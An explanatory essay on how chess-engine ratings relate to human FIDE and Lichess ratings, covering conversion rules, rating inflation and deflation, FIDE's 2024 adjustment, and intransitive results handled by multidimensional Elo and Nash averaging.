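CCRL does not claim that its ratings match FIDE's. Banks advises readers to consult other engine lists too, for a better picture of "an engine's rating relative to others". Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, said in Kaufman's 2020 discussion that he could not accurately answer people who asked for its human rating. To do so, he would have to enter it in a series of FIDE-rated tournaments against a variety of people.

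A few old machines did play that kind of tournament. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a discussion with Laskos, Kaufman pointed to four chess computers that had each played 48 official tournament games in the United States. He would subtract 100 points from their American ratings of 2,325, 2,265, 2,100 and 2,018 to get FIDE equivalents. Someone could find the same machines on SSDF's list and then use engines that appear on both SSDF and CCRL to extend the comparison to CCRL, but Kaufman said he didn't have the time. With only 48 games each, the machines' ratings are also uncertain by up to about 100 points either way, and all four machines are more than a thousand points below today's best engines.

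Matches against grandmasters provide evidence higher up the scale. In the 2020 discussion, Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, gave the example of Rebel Century's 2–2 draw in a four-game match in 2001 with Loek van Wely, then rated 2,714 and tenth in the world. CCRL rated the same program 2,543 and CEGT rated it 2,379. Four games can't show that either rating was wrong, but Deep Fritz 10's results also suggest that the lists' ratings may be too low on the human scale. It beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, while CCRL rated it 2,830 and CEGT rated it 2,659.

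These results suggest that the lists underrated engines of that period compared with humans. Kaufman drew this conclusion in an exchange with Picado (2019), in *CCRL scaling versus human player*. He thought that an engine rated 2,700 on CCRL would earn a FIDE rating above 2,800 if it had a good opening book and CCRL's standard hardware. Engine ratings could therefore be too low by human standards at 2,700 and too high at 3,600, if a point on an engine list represents a smaller difference in strength than a point on FIDE's.

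An engine's rating against humans depends partly on who prepared its openings, which makes the results hard to interpret. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated near 2,600, managed only two draws in eight games against the engine Rybka, despite having White every time. Kaufman estimated Rybka's rating from this match at nearly 3,000. But he had written its opening book himself to avoid easy draws, and he thought Benjamin might have drawn several games against a normal one. In another test, the engine Komodo gave a grandmaster a large time advantage. Without a book, Komodo quickly got a bad position and the grandmaster held a draw. When both sides had to start from a particular opening, Komodo won both games.

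### Converting one scale into the other

Laskos used a rule of thumb for converting CCRL ratings:

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

The two scales agree at 2,800, since 0.70 × 2,800 + 840 = 2,800. Every 100-point difference on CCRL corresponds to 70 points on FIDE, so an engine rated 3,600 on CCRL would have a FIDE rating of 3,360. Below 2,800, the rule raises ratings, so 2,300 on CCRL becomes 2,450 on FIDE. Laskos (2019), in *CCRL scaling versus human player*, worked through the 2,300 example and added another 100 to 150 points for blitz, because engines do especially well against people when time is short.

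The slope of 0.70 has some support. About 25 years earlier, Kaufman had recommended multiplying engine rating gaps by 0.75. He also ran many handicap matches between grandmasters and two engines, Rybka and later Komodo. Komodo was about 300 points stronger on the engine lists, but its results against people were only about 200 points better, a ratio of two-thirds. This evidence is useful because it compares the gaps directly, although the figures are round numbers and the handicaps varied.

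A forum user called nimh took a different approach, comparing how accurately people and engines play and fitting a curve to the results. He had too few games between equally matched players below 1,700 or above 2,800 on FIDE's scale, so he had to extend the curve beyond his data at both ends. This can produce large errors. For an engine rated 1,500 on CCRL, one of his conversion tables gave a FIDE rating of 2,080 and another gave 624. Laskos tested the fit and concluded that there were too few data points and that extending the curve past them was useless.

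The same problem affects any conversion for the strongest engines. No human has a rating of 3,000, so there are no games between humans at that level to compare with an engine's. Laskos conceded that his own straight line probably fails there, and guessed that 100 points between top engines might be worth only 40 to 50 on the human scale. The table applies each proposal to an engine rated 3,600, using the lower slope from 2,800 upwards:

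| Conversion | FIDE equivalent of 3,600 | Expected score against a 2,800 player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 99% |
| Laskos's rule, slope 0.70 | 3,360 | 96% |
| Laskos's guess for top engines, slope 0.40–0.50 | 3,120–3,200 | 86–91% |
| The table from nimh that goes up to 3,600 | 3,130 | 87% |

In a 100-game match, a world-class grandmaster would score about one point by the first calculation and 13 or 14 by the lowest estimates. Kaufman rejected nimh's curve because it equated 100 points at the top of an engine list with only about a dozen human points, a result he called "clearly absurd". I'd be cautious about every row, but the engine is well ahead in all of them.

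The rule also fails for weak engines. Chris Tatham, another participant in the discussion, had written an engine rated 1,441 on CCRL's blitz list, which Laskos's rule converts to about 1,850. Tatham scored 28% against the engine, which suggests it was about 160 points stronger than he was, or around 1,620 based on his last official rating of 1,456. He thought his play had declined since that rating, which would lower the estimate, though knowing the engine's weaknesses helped him, which would raise it. On the Free Internet Chess Server, where it had played several thousand games against people, the engine was rated 2,000 to 2,100.

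SmallChess, the developer of a chess app, had a similar experience with an engine rated about 1,950 on CCRL. The rule gives it a FIDE rating of about 2,200, but users rated well below 1,900 complained that they could beat it convincingly. The app ran on phones rather than on CCRL's standard hardware, which may explain part of the difference.

Conversions also go out of date when a rating list changes its calculation. Laskos proposed his rule years before CCRL did so in January 2024. His rule would give Rustic a supposed human rating 84 points lower after the change than before it, although the engine played exactly as before. Kaufman welcomed the change because it brought CCRL's method closer to ordinary Elo, but in *CCRL question re bayeselo* (2024) he said that the lower ratings on the list don't match human ratings as well anyway.

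### Putting engines on a server with people

Public chess servers seem to offer a way around these problems, because people and programs can play on the same site. Computer Chess Index (2026), an engine list that rates a player of random moves at zero, runs 12 of its engines and settings as bots on Lichess. For each of these bots, and for one run by someone else, it publishes a rating from its own engine matches and a Lichess rating, for both blitz and bullet, an even faster form of chess.

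On 19 May 2026, the strongest Stockfish bot had a blitz rating of 3,582 on the index and 2,981 on Lichess. The index fitted a straight line to its data:

Lichess rating = index rating / 1.8225 + 987

Every 100 points on the index therefore correspond to about 55 on Lichess. The line predicts 2,952 for the strongest Stockfish bot, close to its actual rating, but 987 for the random player, whose actual blitz rating was 446. The two scales can also rank engines differently. Sykora was 63 points below Anodos on the index's blitz scale but 210 points above it on Lichess. The index describes its data as consistent enough to fit a line, but it advises caution and hasn't used the line to recalibrate its ratings.

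Even a perfect fit would connect the index only to bot ratings on Lichess, which can differ from human ratings there. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (Kaufman, 2021), the programmer Amanj Sherwany reported that his engine Zahak was rated about 2,400 on Lichess and 3,270 on CCRL. Zahak played its rated games mostly against other bots, including many versions of Stockfish, because people usually chose casual games, which don't affect ratings. Lichess also uses a different rating system, Glicko-2, but that alone wouldn't explain a gap of nearly 900 points.

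A chess program's rating can depend heavily on whether it plays people or bots. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2024) describes a neural network that was trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations and chooses moves without looking ahead. The same network had a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 when it played people and 2,299 when it played bots. If two different players were 596 points apart, the stronger one should score 97% against the other.

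Ruoss and colleagues suggested three explanations for the difference between the two ratings. First, people tend to resign when they are clearly losing, but bots play on, and the network sometimes failed to win from a winning position. Second, bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Third, most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the ratings of the two groups may not be properly aligned. The first two explanations concern the network's real strength against different opponents, and the third concerns the rating scale. We can't separate these effects using the two ratings alone.

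A better link would use bots whose ratings come mainly from games against people. A participant in the 2021 discussion called Ferdy found one, MiniHuman, with a Lichess blitz rating of 2,433. Only one of its 141 opponents was a bot. Twenty-four had broken Lichess's rules, but Lichess refunds rating points lost to such players. Ferdy proposed running the same network under CCRL's conditions to connect the two scales at one point. *How Chessiverse Bot Ratings Work* (Pettersson, 2025) describes a commercial site that uses anchor bots in a similar way to match the ratings of more than 600 other bots to human blitz ratings on Lichess.

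### Where a language model's chess rating comes from

Some researchers now rate language models at chess by having them play an engine at set strength levels. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master* with ChessLLM, a language model they had trained further on chess games. They reported a rating of 1,788 against Stockfish and described it as professional level, although 1,788 is a club player's rating on FIDE's scale.

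ChessLLM's rating of 1,788 isn't on FIDE's scale, however. According to Stockfish's documentation, its developers anchored the engine's Elo settings to CCRL's blitz list. ChessLLM's rating therefore depends on games against a weakened engine, whose own rating depends on games between engines. Laskos's rule would convert 1,788 to about 2,090, while nimh's two tables would give about 1,860 and 2,530, the second of which is grandmaster strength. SmallChess's experience suggests that even 1,788 could be too high. The rating is still useful for comparing language models tested against the same Stockfish settings, but it is weak evidence of which people ChessLLM could beat.

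Kaufman suggested a more direct method for engines in 2019. Chess.com offers Komodo at different strength levels, each with a blitz rating based on games against people. The rating is roughly 700 plus 100 times the level. A program tested against those levels would get a rating based on human results, although on chess.com's scale rather than FIDE's.

Kaufman trusted the ratings of about the first 15 levels, which go up to around 2,200. At higher levels, people cheated by using engines, which pushed Komodo's ratings down. The formula gives level 19 a rating of 2,600, but Kaufman put it at about 2,850 on FIDE's blitz scale because it had beaten nearly every grandmaster it played. At full strength on one processor core, Komodo conceded one point in about 20 games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Kaufman estimated from that result that its FIDE blitz rating was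 about 3,400.

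## How can ratings rise or spread out without a gain in strength?

Chess players and engine testers both complain about inflated ratings, but they often mean different things. Lichess defines inflation as a rise in a pool's ratings with no matching rise in skill. Ratings on a human list can drift up or down without a change in skill as players join and leave. A small group that plays only its own members can push one person's rating far too high. On engine lists, the gaps between the same engines can stretch or shrink depending on how testers run the games.

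### How newcomers move a human list

When two players with the same K play each other, one gains exactly as many points as the other loses, so the pool's total changes only when people join or leave. Someone who joins at 1,400 and quits at 1,300 leaves 100 points to the other players. A junior who joins at 1,000, improves, and retires at 1,600 takes 600 points out of the pool, and the remaining players' ratings fall even though they play as well as before.

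A stable average rating doesn't prove that standards have stayed the same either. As *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out, if everyone improves by the same amount, the differences between their ratings don't change.

FIDE's problem in recent years has been deflation. The statistician Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, blamed it mainly on newcomers whose first ratings were too low. Between 2010 and 2013, 46% of new players started between 1,600 and 1,899. Those who started very low tended to gain points in their next games and those who started above 2,000 tended to lose them, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. After 2015, far more players started low, most often between 1,000 and 1,199.

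Players rated near 1,000 scored 19% against opponents rated near 1,400, although FIDE's table predicted 8%. Over 100 such games, the higher-rated players score 11 fewer game points than expected. With a K of 20, they lose 220 rating points in total. They are then slightly underrated and take rating points from their next opponents. Juniors have a K of 40, so they gain twice as much as their opponents lose, which puts some points back into the pool. But when two improving juniors play each other, any points one gains come from the other, so both can stay underrated.

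Sonas thought the deflation had eventually reached the top of the list. The number of players rated 2,200 or higher stayed between about 20,000 and 21,000 from 2010 onwards, although the whole list grew enormously. He also found that the number of players above 2,600 was falling from month to month. If he is right, part of any recent increase in the engines' lead over the best humans comes from falling human ratings.

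### FIDE's 2024 adjustment

FIDE's ratings had also spread out. Over five years of games, players with a 200-point advantage scored 68% instead of the 76% that Elo predicts. A score of 68% corresponds to a gap of about 130 points. Sonas found that the results of players rated between 1,000 and 2,000 implied gaps only about 60% as large as the published ones. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from separate data. Extending the trend among players above 2,000 down to the bottom of the list shifted the ratings there by nearly 400 points.

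On 1 March 2024, FIDE gave every player below 2,000 a one-off increase:

increase = 0.40 × (2,000 − rating)

FIDE raised ratings of 1,000 to 1,400 and ratings of 1,500 to 1,700, but left ratings of 2,000 or above unchanged. Its formula shrinks every rating gap below 2,000 to 60% of its former size, which matches Sonas's estimate. About 350,000 players were eligible, according to *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300 000 Players*.

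To slow any new deflation, FIDE raised the minimum rating from 1,000 to 1,400 and added two imaginary draws against 1,800-rated opponents to newcomers' first results. Sonas had tested the changes on past games and found that, if FIDE had made them in January 2022, they would have removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall over the next two years. The rest would have remained because the adjustment didn't change the ratings of players above 2,000.

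The later evidence is less clear. The blogger vladchess, in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, found that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and concluded that deflation had continued. However, about 3,500 new players joined each month. If most started with low ratings, the average would have fallen without any existing player losing a point. A better test would be whether 200-point favourites now score closer to 76%.

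The new minimum also caused errors in the rating list. FIDE's *Recent changes in rating calculations* (2025) reported that players who had dropped below 1,400 were not returning to the list correctly when they qualified again. FIDE had to reprocess old results, which slightly changed some of their opponents' ratings too.

### Claude Bloodgood's closed pool

Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia, organised chess in his prison and played a huge number of rated games against other inmates. By 1996 his US Chess Federation rating was about 2,700, the second-highest in the country, though he was a capable player and not a grandmaster.

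His rating may have described games inside the prison well. Suppose the other inmates had an average rating of 1,900 and he scored 99% against them. That score implies a lead of about 800 points, so 2,700 would be the right rating. But if inmates rated 1,900 would have been rated only 1,200 outside, the same results would make him a 2,000 player, and nobody could detect the 700-point error from games within the prison.

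New inmates could also keep adding points to the pool, even if nobody lost on purpose. If an inmate received a first rating of 1,500, lost 100 points and then left the prison, those 100 points would stay with the remaining players, and the strongest would tend to collect the most.

Football has a milder version of this problem. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) gives newly promoted clubs slightly higher starting ratings than the clubs they replace, which adds a few points to the league each season. International matches normally correct the error, but a league whose clubs play few of them can stay overrated.

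A player can also gain points in an open pool if the rules are favorable, as FIDE's 400-point rule was for top grandmasters facing much weaker opponents. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes a report that Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1,800.

Sonas estimated how many rating points top players would lose after FIDE lifted the rule in October 2025. Players rated between 2,600 and 2,799 had scored 96.5% in 199 games against opponents below 2,000, or about 12.5 points out of 13. A grandmaster with this result over 13 games would gain about five rating points with the rule but lose about five without it.

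### Why one engine has several ratings

Stockfish 17.1 was rated nearly 3,800 on CCRL's blitz list and 3,600 on its slower list. De Billoëz concluded that at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Kominek disagreed, describing the lists as two unconnected pools whose ratings could each correctly predict results among their own engines. In his view, fast games separate engines more clearly because engines make more mistakes in them, giving the stronger engine more chances to exploit those mistakes.

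Suppose a blitz list and a list for slower games both rate an older engine at 2,800, and Stockfish is 800 points ahead of it on the slower list. If every gap is a quarter larger in blitz, Stockfish leads by 1,000 points there and is rated 3,800, compared with 3,600 on the slower list, though it is no stronger and neither list has drifted over time. A difference in the lists' starting levels could also add 200 points, so we can't work out from the top rating alone how much wider the gaps are.

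Kominek found that the rating gaps between Stockfish versions were largest at quite short time controls, but smaller at extremely short ones, where the engines played too badly to exploit each other's mistakes.

The choice of openings can matter just as much. Kominek compared ten top engines with twelve others rated about 160 points lower, in games from each of the 324 starting positions used in Chess324. The average gap between the groups ranged from 84 to 245 points, depending on the position. The normal starting position of chess was the third worst at separating the groups and had the third-highest draw rate.

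Testers' choice of openings therefore affects the size of the gaps. CCRL and CEGT use balanced openings. Banks explained in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that the top engines draw many of these games because they search too deeply to outsmart each other easily. Pohl (2026), who runs his own engine list, uses openings designed to prevent draws. One side typically starts with an advantage worth about a pawn, and the engines then swap sides and play the same opening again.

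### Why draws limit the gap

Forced draws, which held back the newer Stockfish versions in Kominek's experiment, put a ceiling on the rating gap. Let f be the share of games that the weaker engine can draw, and suppose that the stronger engine wins all the other games. Its score is then 1 − f/2, and the gap is

gap = 400 × log10((2 − f) / f)

| Draws the weaker side can force | Stronger side's score | Largest possible gap |
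|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 511 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |

If 80% of games are draws, even an engine that plays perfectly can't get more than 70 points ahead in a direct match. One participant in De Billoëz's discussion said that Crafty, a much weaker engine, almost always gets a draw within about ten games against the latest Stockfish from the normal starting position. If Crafty drew one game and lost nine, Stockfish's lead would be limited to about 510 points.

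On a blitz list from SCCT, Stockfish scored 57% with 84% draws, so it won about 15% of its games and lost about 1%. That score corresponds to a rating lead of only about 50 points. Some testers prefer to leave out the draws. *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* describes a method in which engines replay each drawn game until one of them wins. If Stockfish kept winning 15 decisive games for every one it lost, its lead would be about 470 points. That figure is rough because it depends on a handful of losses, but the same results can produce very different rating gaps depending on how draws are treated.

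Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, ran into similar limits with Elo. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes a rating system that lets the chance of a draw depend on the players' strength. The International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted this system in 2023.

Draws limit the rating gap that a direct match can produce, but gaps added across a chain of matches can exceed that limit. Suppose three engines differ greatly in strength, but each draws 80% of its games against any stronger engine and loses the rest. The best engine scores 60% against the middle one, which scores 60% against the weakest. Adding the two gaps puts the best engine 141 points ahead of the weakest, which corresponds to an expected score of 69%, but it would still score only 60% in a direct match. Long chains of engines can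 therefore produce large rating gaps that would not appear in direct matches.

### How copies of a player change the ratings

Ratings can change even when every player's chance of beating every other player stays the same. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three players and no draws. A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%, so A is clearly the strongest and C the weakest.

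The direct matches imply that A is 35 points ahead of B, B is 14 ahead of C, and A is 382 ahead of C. These gaps can't all be right, since 35 and 14 add up to only 49. If each pair plays equally often, the best fit puts C at 0, B at 99 and A at 221. A is then expected to score 0.67 against B and 0.78 against C. The sum, 1.45, equals A's actual total of 0.55 plus 0.90, but the predictions for individual pairs are all wrong by around 12 percentage points.

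Now add more players who get exactly the same results as B, and let every pair play equally often:

| Copies of B | A's lead over C | A's predicted score against C | A's true score against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 | 78% | 90% |
| 3 | 145 | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 88 | 62% | 90% |

With ten copies of B, most of A's and C's games are against some version of B, so those close matches largely determine the ratings, and A's 90% score against C now counts for very little. Lanctot and colleagues report a gap of 98 points for ten copies, slightly larger than the fit here gives, but the effect is the same. Adding more copies would bring the gap down towards 49.

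Copying C instead increases A's lead over B, from 122 points to 296 with ten copies of C, because A keeps beating opponents that B can barely beat. The ratings then predict that A will score 85% against B, but its true score is still 55%. An engine that is unusually good at beating weak opponents could gain a large lead this way on a list with many weak engines.

### Do computer ratings always inflate?

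Pohl told De Billoëz that computer ratings "are always inflating", in both slow and fast games, and pointed to SSDF's decisions to lower the ratings on its list. Kominek had argued earlier in the discussion that inflation doesn't apply to lists that calculate ratings from all their games at once. Such a list doesn't carry points over from last month's ratings, so newcomers can't add or remove points as they do on FIDE's list.

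I think Kominek is right about drift. SSDF lowered its ratings to match human results, which shows that they were too high relative to human ratings, but not that an unchanged engine's rating was rising. Leela Zero's ratings did inflate, because the project added each gain to the previous total.

Ratings can still spread out or shift when all the games are fitted at once. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) describes a method that uses only results, not earlier ratings, yet the gap between two groups of players still grows without limit if one always beats the other. A fitted list can also change when its testers add engines or choose a new anchor. Pohl's practical warning is therefore sounder than his explanation, since a high rating on an engine list can still exaggerate an engine's lead over people.

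Kominek prefers to say that rating scales stretch and compress. He found that Stockfish versions up to 11 tended to widen the gaps on his list, while later versions narrowed them, so the final ratings were a compromise. He also suggested that human ratings are compressed because people often agree to quick draws. Sonas's data don't fit this explanation very well, because favourites fell furthest short of their expected scores among weaker players. Games between masters came closer to the predictions, although masters have at least as much reason to agree a draw.

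The two views lead to different corrections. Suppose an engine rated 3,600 should be rated 3,360 on the human scale, as Laskos's rule implies. If the whole list is too high, we should subtract 240 points from every engine, and one rated 2,000 drops to 1,760. If the list is stretched as his rule assumes, the weaker engine rises to 2,240. Both corrections leave the top engine 560 points ahead of a 2,800-rated grandmaster, but they differ by 480 points for the weaker engine. Games between weak engines and people could therefore help decide between them, though the reports from Tatham and SmallChess point in opposite directions.

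The two views also have different implications for future progress. If the best engine gains another 100 points, its lead over humans grows by 100 on Pohl's view, but by only 70 if the list stretches a 70-point gap to 100. The best engine would be level with the best humans only if the whole list were 800 points too high, whereas SSDF's corrections came to about 280 points over 15 years. Stretching alone can't account for the lead if the two scales agree at 2,800, because an engine above that point stays above it however much the gaps are shrunk to correct for stretching.

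## What happens to ratings when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A?

Intransitivity is a pattern of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo ratings can't represent this pattern, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Researchers have found such cycles among game programs and human players, mostly at middling levels of skill. They know much less about cycles among very strong players, whose ratings matter most for claims of superhuman play.

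### Equal ratings, one-sided games

Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors. One always chooses rock, another always paper and the third always scissors. Each always beats one opponent and always loses to the other. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a score of 50% in every match, although the winner is always certain.

The same thing happens in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide 100 troops among five battlefields. The larger force takes each battlefield, and whoever takes more battlefields wins. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, studied the divisions that people chose when they played on Facebook. Three popular ones form a cycle if players assign their forces to the battlefields at random:

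- 33-33-32-1-1 always beats the even split, 20-20-20-20-20.
- The even split always beats 35-35-10-10-10.
- 35-35-10-10-10 beats 33-33-32-1-1 in 90% of games.

If each pair plays equally often, an Elo fit rates the highest of the three only about 46 points above the lowest. The fit gives 33-33-32-1-1 a 57% chance of beating 35-35-10-10-10, but it actually wins 10% of those games.

### When the order is consistent but the odds don't multiply

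Ratings can fail even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players of whom the first beats both of the others and the second beats the third. The first player wins only narrowly, but the second wins against the third almost every time. With scores of 55% and 95%, and equal numbers of games between each pair, the best Elo fit gives these predictions:

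| Match | Actual score | Score predicted by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| First against second | 55% | 39% |
| First against third | 55% | 71% |
| Second against third | 95% | 79% |

The first player beats both opponents, yet Elo puts the second player 77 rating points higher. An Elo fit to a complete round robin always ranks players by total score, and the second player scores 1.40 points per round of matches while the first scores 1.10. An engine that beats weak opponents by a wide margin can therefore be rated above one that beats it.

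Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. Player i's expected score against player j is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)))

The stronger player is always the favourite, but the odds are closer to even if either player has low consistency. Strengths of 2.01, 1.19 and 0, with consistencies of 0.10, 2.47 and 1, reproduce all three results in the table. The first player is the strongest but too inconsistent to beat the third by much.

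They also fitted this model to more than 4.7 million games between strong players on Lichess. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the fitted model put the players in a consistent order. In the computer game StarCraft II, the order was less clear even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result is reassuring, but people who play each other that often are probably close in rating, so it is weak evidence about the pairs far apart in rating for which engine ratings are most uncertain.

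### Splitting a results table in two

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to separate the part of a results table that ratings can represent from the part they can't. The first step is to convert every score into an Elo gap. If A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C, and C scores 61% against A, the gaps are 200, 200 and 80 points.

Each player's rating is then the average of their gaps against everyone in the table, counting a gap of zero against themselves. A's rating is (0 + 200 − 80) / 3 = 40, B's is 0 and C's is −40. Subtracting the gaps between these ratings from the actual gaps leaves a remainder:

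| Match | Actual gap | Gap between ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| B against C | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| C against A | 80 | −80 | 160 |

The remainder is a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle, with each player 160 points ahead of the next. The ratings predict that A will score 61% against C, but C actually scores 61% against A. An ordinary Elo fit gives slightly different ratings (34, 0 and −34) but also wrongly predicts that A will outscore C.

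Ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if the gaps around every loop of three players add up to zero. Here they add up to 480, which leaves a remainder of 160 points per match. However, a large remainder doesn't prove there is a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues' three players have a remainder of about 170 points per match, even though their order is consistent. This is why the paper's method doesn't start by subtracting an Elo rating.

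The size of the cyclic part also affects how much ratings depend on who plays whom. If A and C never meet, the other two matches put A 400 points above C. If nearly all the games are between A and C, C comes out about 80 points above A. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds that a larger cyclic part allows the final ratings to take a wider range of values. It proposes measuring intransitivity by the ratio of the overall size of the cyclic part to that of the part ratings can express. A ratio below 1 means that the part ratings can express is larger. For the gaps in the table above, the ratio is about 2.8.

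The measure is hard to use on a real rating list because it needs a result for every pair of players, and people often use Elo because many of those results are missing.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed keeping the ratings and adding numbers that describe the cyclic part. In the simplest version of their multidimensional Elo, each player has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y. The predicted gap between players i and j is

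gap = (r_i − r_j) + (x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j)

The first bracket is ordinary Elo. The second depends on how the two players' styles interact, so it can help i against one opponent and hurt i against another. In the example above, the pairs (13.6, 0) for A, (−6.8, 11.8) for B and (−6.8, −11.8) for C make the second bracket about 160 in every match around the cycle, which is the amount the ratings left out.

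They tested the method on seven versions of AlphaGo and Zen, a commercial Go program. Two of the AlphaGo versions were stripped down. One relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on its policy network, which suggests moves. Tuyls and colleagues had found that these two versions form a cycle with Zen:

| Match | Actual score | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
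| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while multidimensional Elo gets all three right. Multidimensional Elo also cuts the total error across all eight programs from 0.85 to 0.35 on one measure. But eight programs make only 28 pairings, so a model with three numbers per program was likely to fit better than a model with one anyway.

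Predicting results that a model hasn't seen is a stricter test. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in tables from many different games. On average, their own method predicted the hidden results better than multidimensional Elo did, with fewer numbers per player. Extra numbers didn't always help. In tables of random results they made the predictions worse, because the models were fitting noise, and the researchers couldn't explain why they also failed to help in Connect Four.

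The extra numbers also make the results harder to interpret. They can predict who will win a match, but they don't rank the players overall. They are no use for a new player until that player has played enough games for them to be estimated.

### Nash averaging

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that an average over a pool assumes that every opponent in it is equally likely. Balduzzi and colleagues' second proposal, Nash averaging, calculates the weights from the results. It uses a game in which two managers each pick a player, or a random mix of players, to represent them. At least one mix never does worse than break even on average, whatever the other manager picks. If several mixes qualify, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. It then rates each player by their average gap against that mix.

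For A, B and C above, the mix is 5/12 A, 1/6 B and 5/12 C. A's average gap against this mix is 200 × 1/6 − 80 × 5/12 = 0, and B and C also average zero, so Nash averaging rates all three equally. Adding a copy of C doesn't change these ratings because the two copies share C's weight, whereas extra copies can badly distort Elo ratings.

The main drawback of Nash averages is that they can jump. If C's lead over A shrank from 80 points to one, all three players would still be rated zero. If A led C by one point instead, A would beat everyone and the mix would consist entirely of A. B's rating would then fall from 0 to −200, although none of B's own results had changed. Most matches are far too imprecise to detect the two-point change that causes this fall.

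Nash averaging can also change whether programs appear superhuman. Balduzzi and colleagues used it to compare 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. Some programs beat the human on a simple average, but with Nash weights the human tied for first. They concluded that the choice of games had favoured the programs. The tie is weaker evidence of equal skill than it sounds, because Nash averaging always gives equal ratings to all the players in its mix.

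Researchers haven't agreed on a replacement for Elo. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses α-Rank, which ranks strategies by how well they survive in a simulated population whose members keep switching to more successful strategies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) discusses Nash averaging and methods adapted from voting, but notes that Elo remains widely used, including for language models. None of these methods can reveal a weakness that no player in the pool exploits.

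### How common are cycles among Go programs?

Tuyls and colleagues found no cycles among the AlphaGo versions alone, but one appeared when they added Zen, a program DeepMind hadn't built. The value version scored only 40% against Zen, even though it beat the policy version, which won every game against Zen.

Zen's 60% score is the least certain result in this cycle. Similar pairs in the data played about 60 to 130 games. Over 60 games, a 60% score is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%, so chance could explain it. But even with a 50% score, Zen's opponent would have done far worse than the other two results suggested.

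*Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also found a clear order among AlphaGo versions, but it adds little independent evidence because it too studied seven AlphaGo variants. Its wider sample of Go strategies showed a noticeably different pattern, so the clear order may come from how DeepMind built and trained its programs rather than from Go itself.

### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for cycles in people's online games. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, or about 11.5 million from 2013 to 2020, and added games from the Free Internet Chess Server. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and counted cycles of three bands. Cycles were most common between ratings of 1,300 and 1,700 and became rarer towards both ends of the scale.

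Treating rating bands as players can hide cycles in two ways. A band averages over many people with different styles, so cycles between individuals can disappear. The researchers also had no games for some pairs of bands, and filled those gaps with the scores that Elo predicts, which can't contain a cycle. If most of the gaps involved very high or very low ratings, where fewer people play, filling them this way made cycles look rarer there.

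*JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). It also grouped players by rating, so it may share some of these problems.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of intransitivity. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Middling players can win or lose because of their style, but skill matters much more among the best players. If this is right, Elo should work best for the strongest players.

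Part of the argument in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" is a proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player first places stones in their own half of the board in a pattern that identifies their strategy. Both players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. The proof shows how complicated cycles can be at intermediate skill levels, but nobody trying to win would play like this. It also doesn't show that cycles become rare at the highest skill levels.

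The researchers tested this on nine games. For eight of them, they created about 1,000 players per game from standard search programs and played every pair against each other. They varied how far ahead the programs looked and added some that tried to lose. The results had the expected shape, but the games were small and did not include chess or full-sized Go. They used three-by-three and four-by-four boards for Go and a three-by-three board for Hex, and the other games included noughts and crosses and Connect Four.

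For the ninth game, StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 players from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar. They acknowledge that these players don't represent the game as a whole, because DeepMind trained many of them specifically to beat earlier ones.

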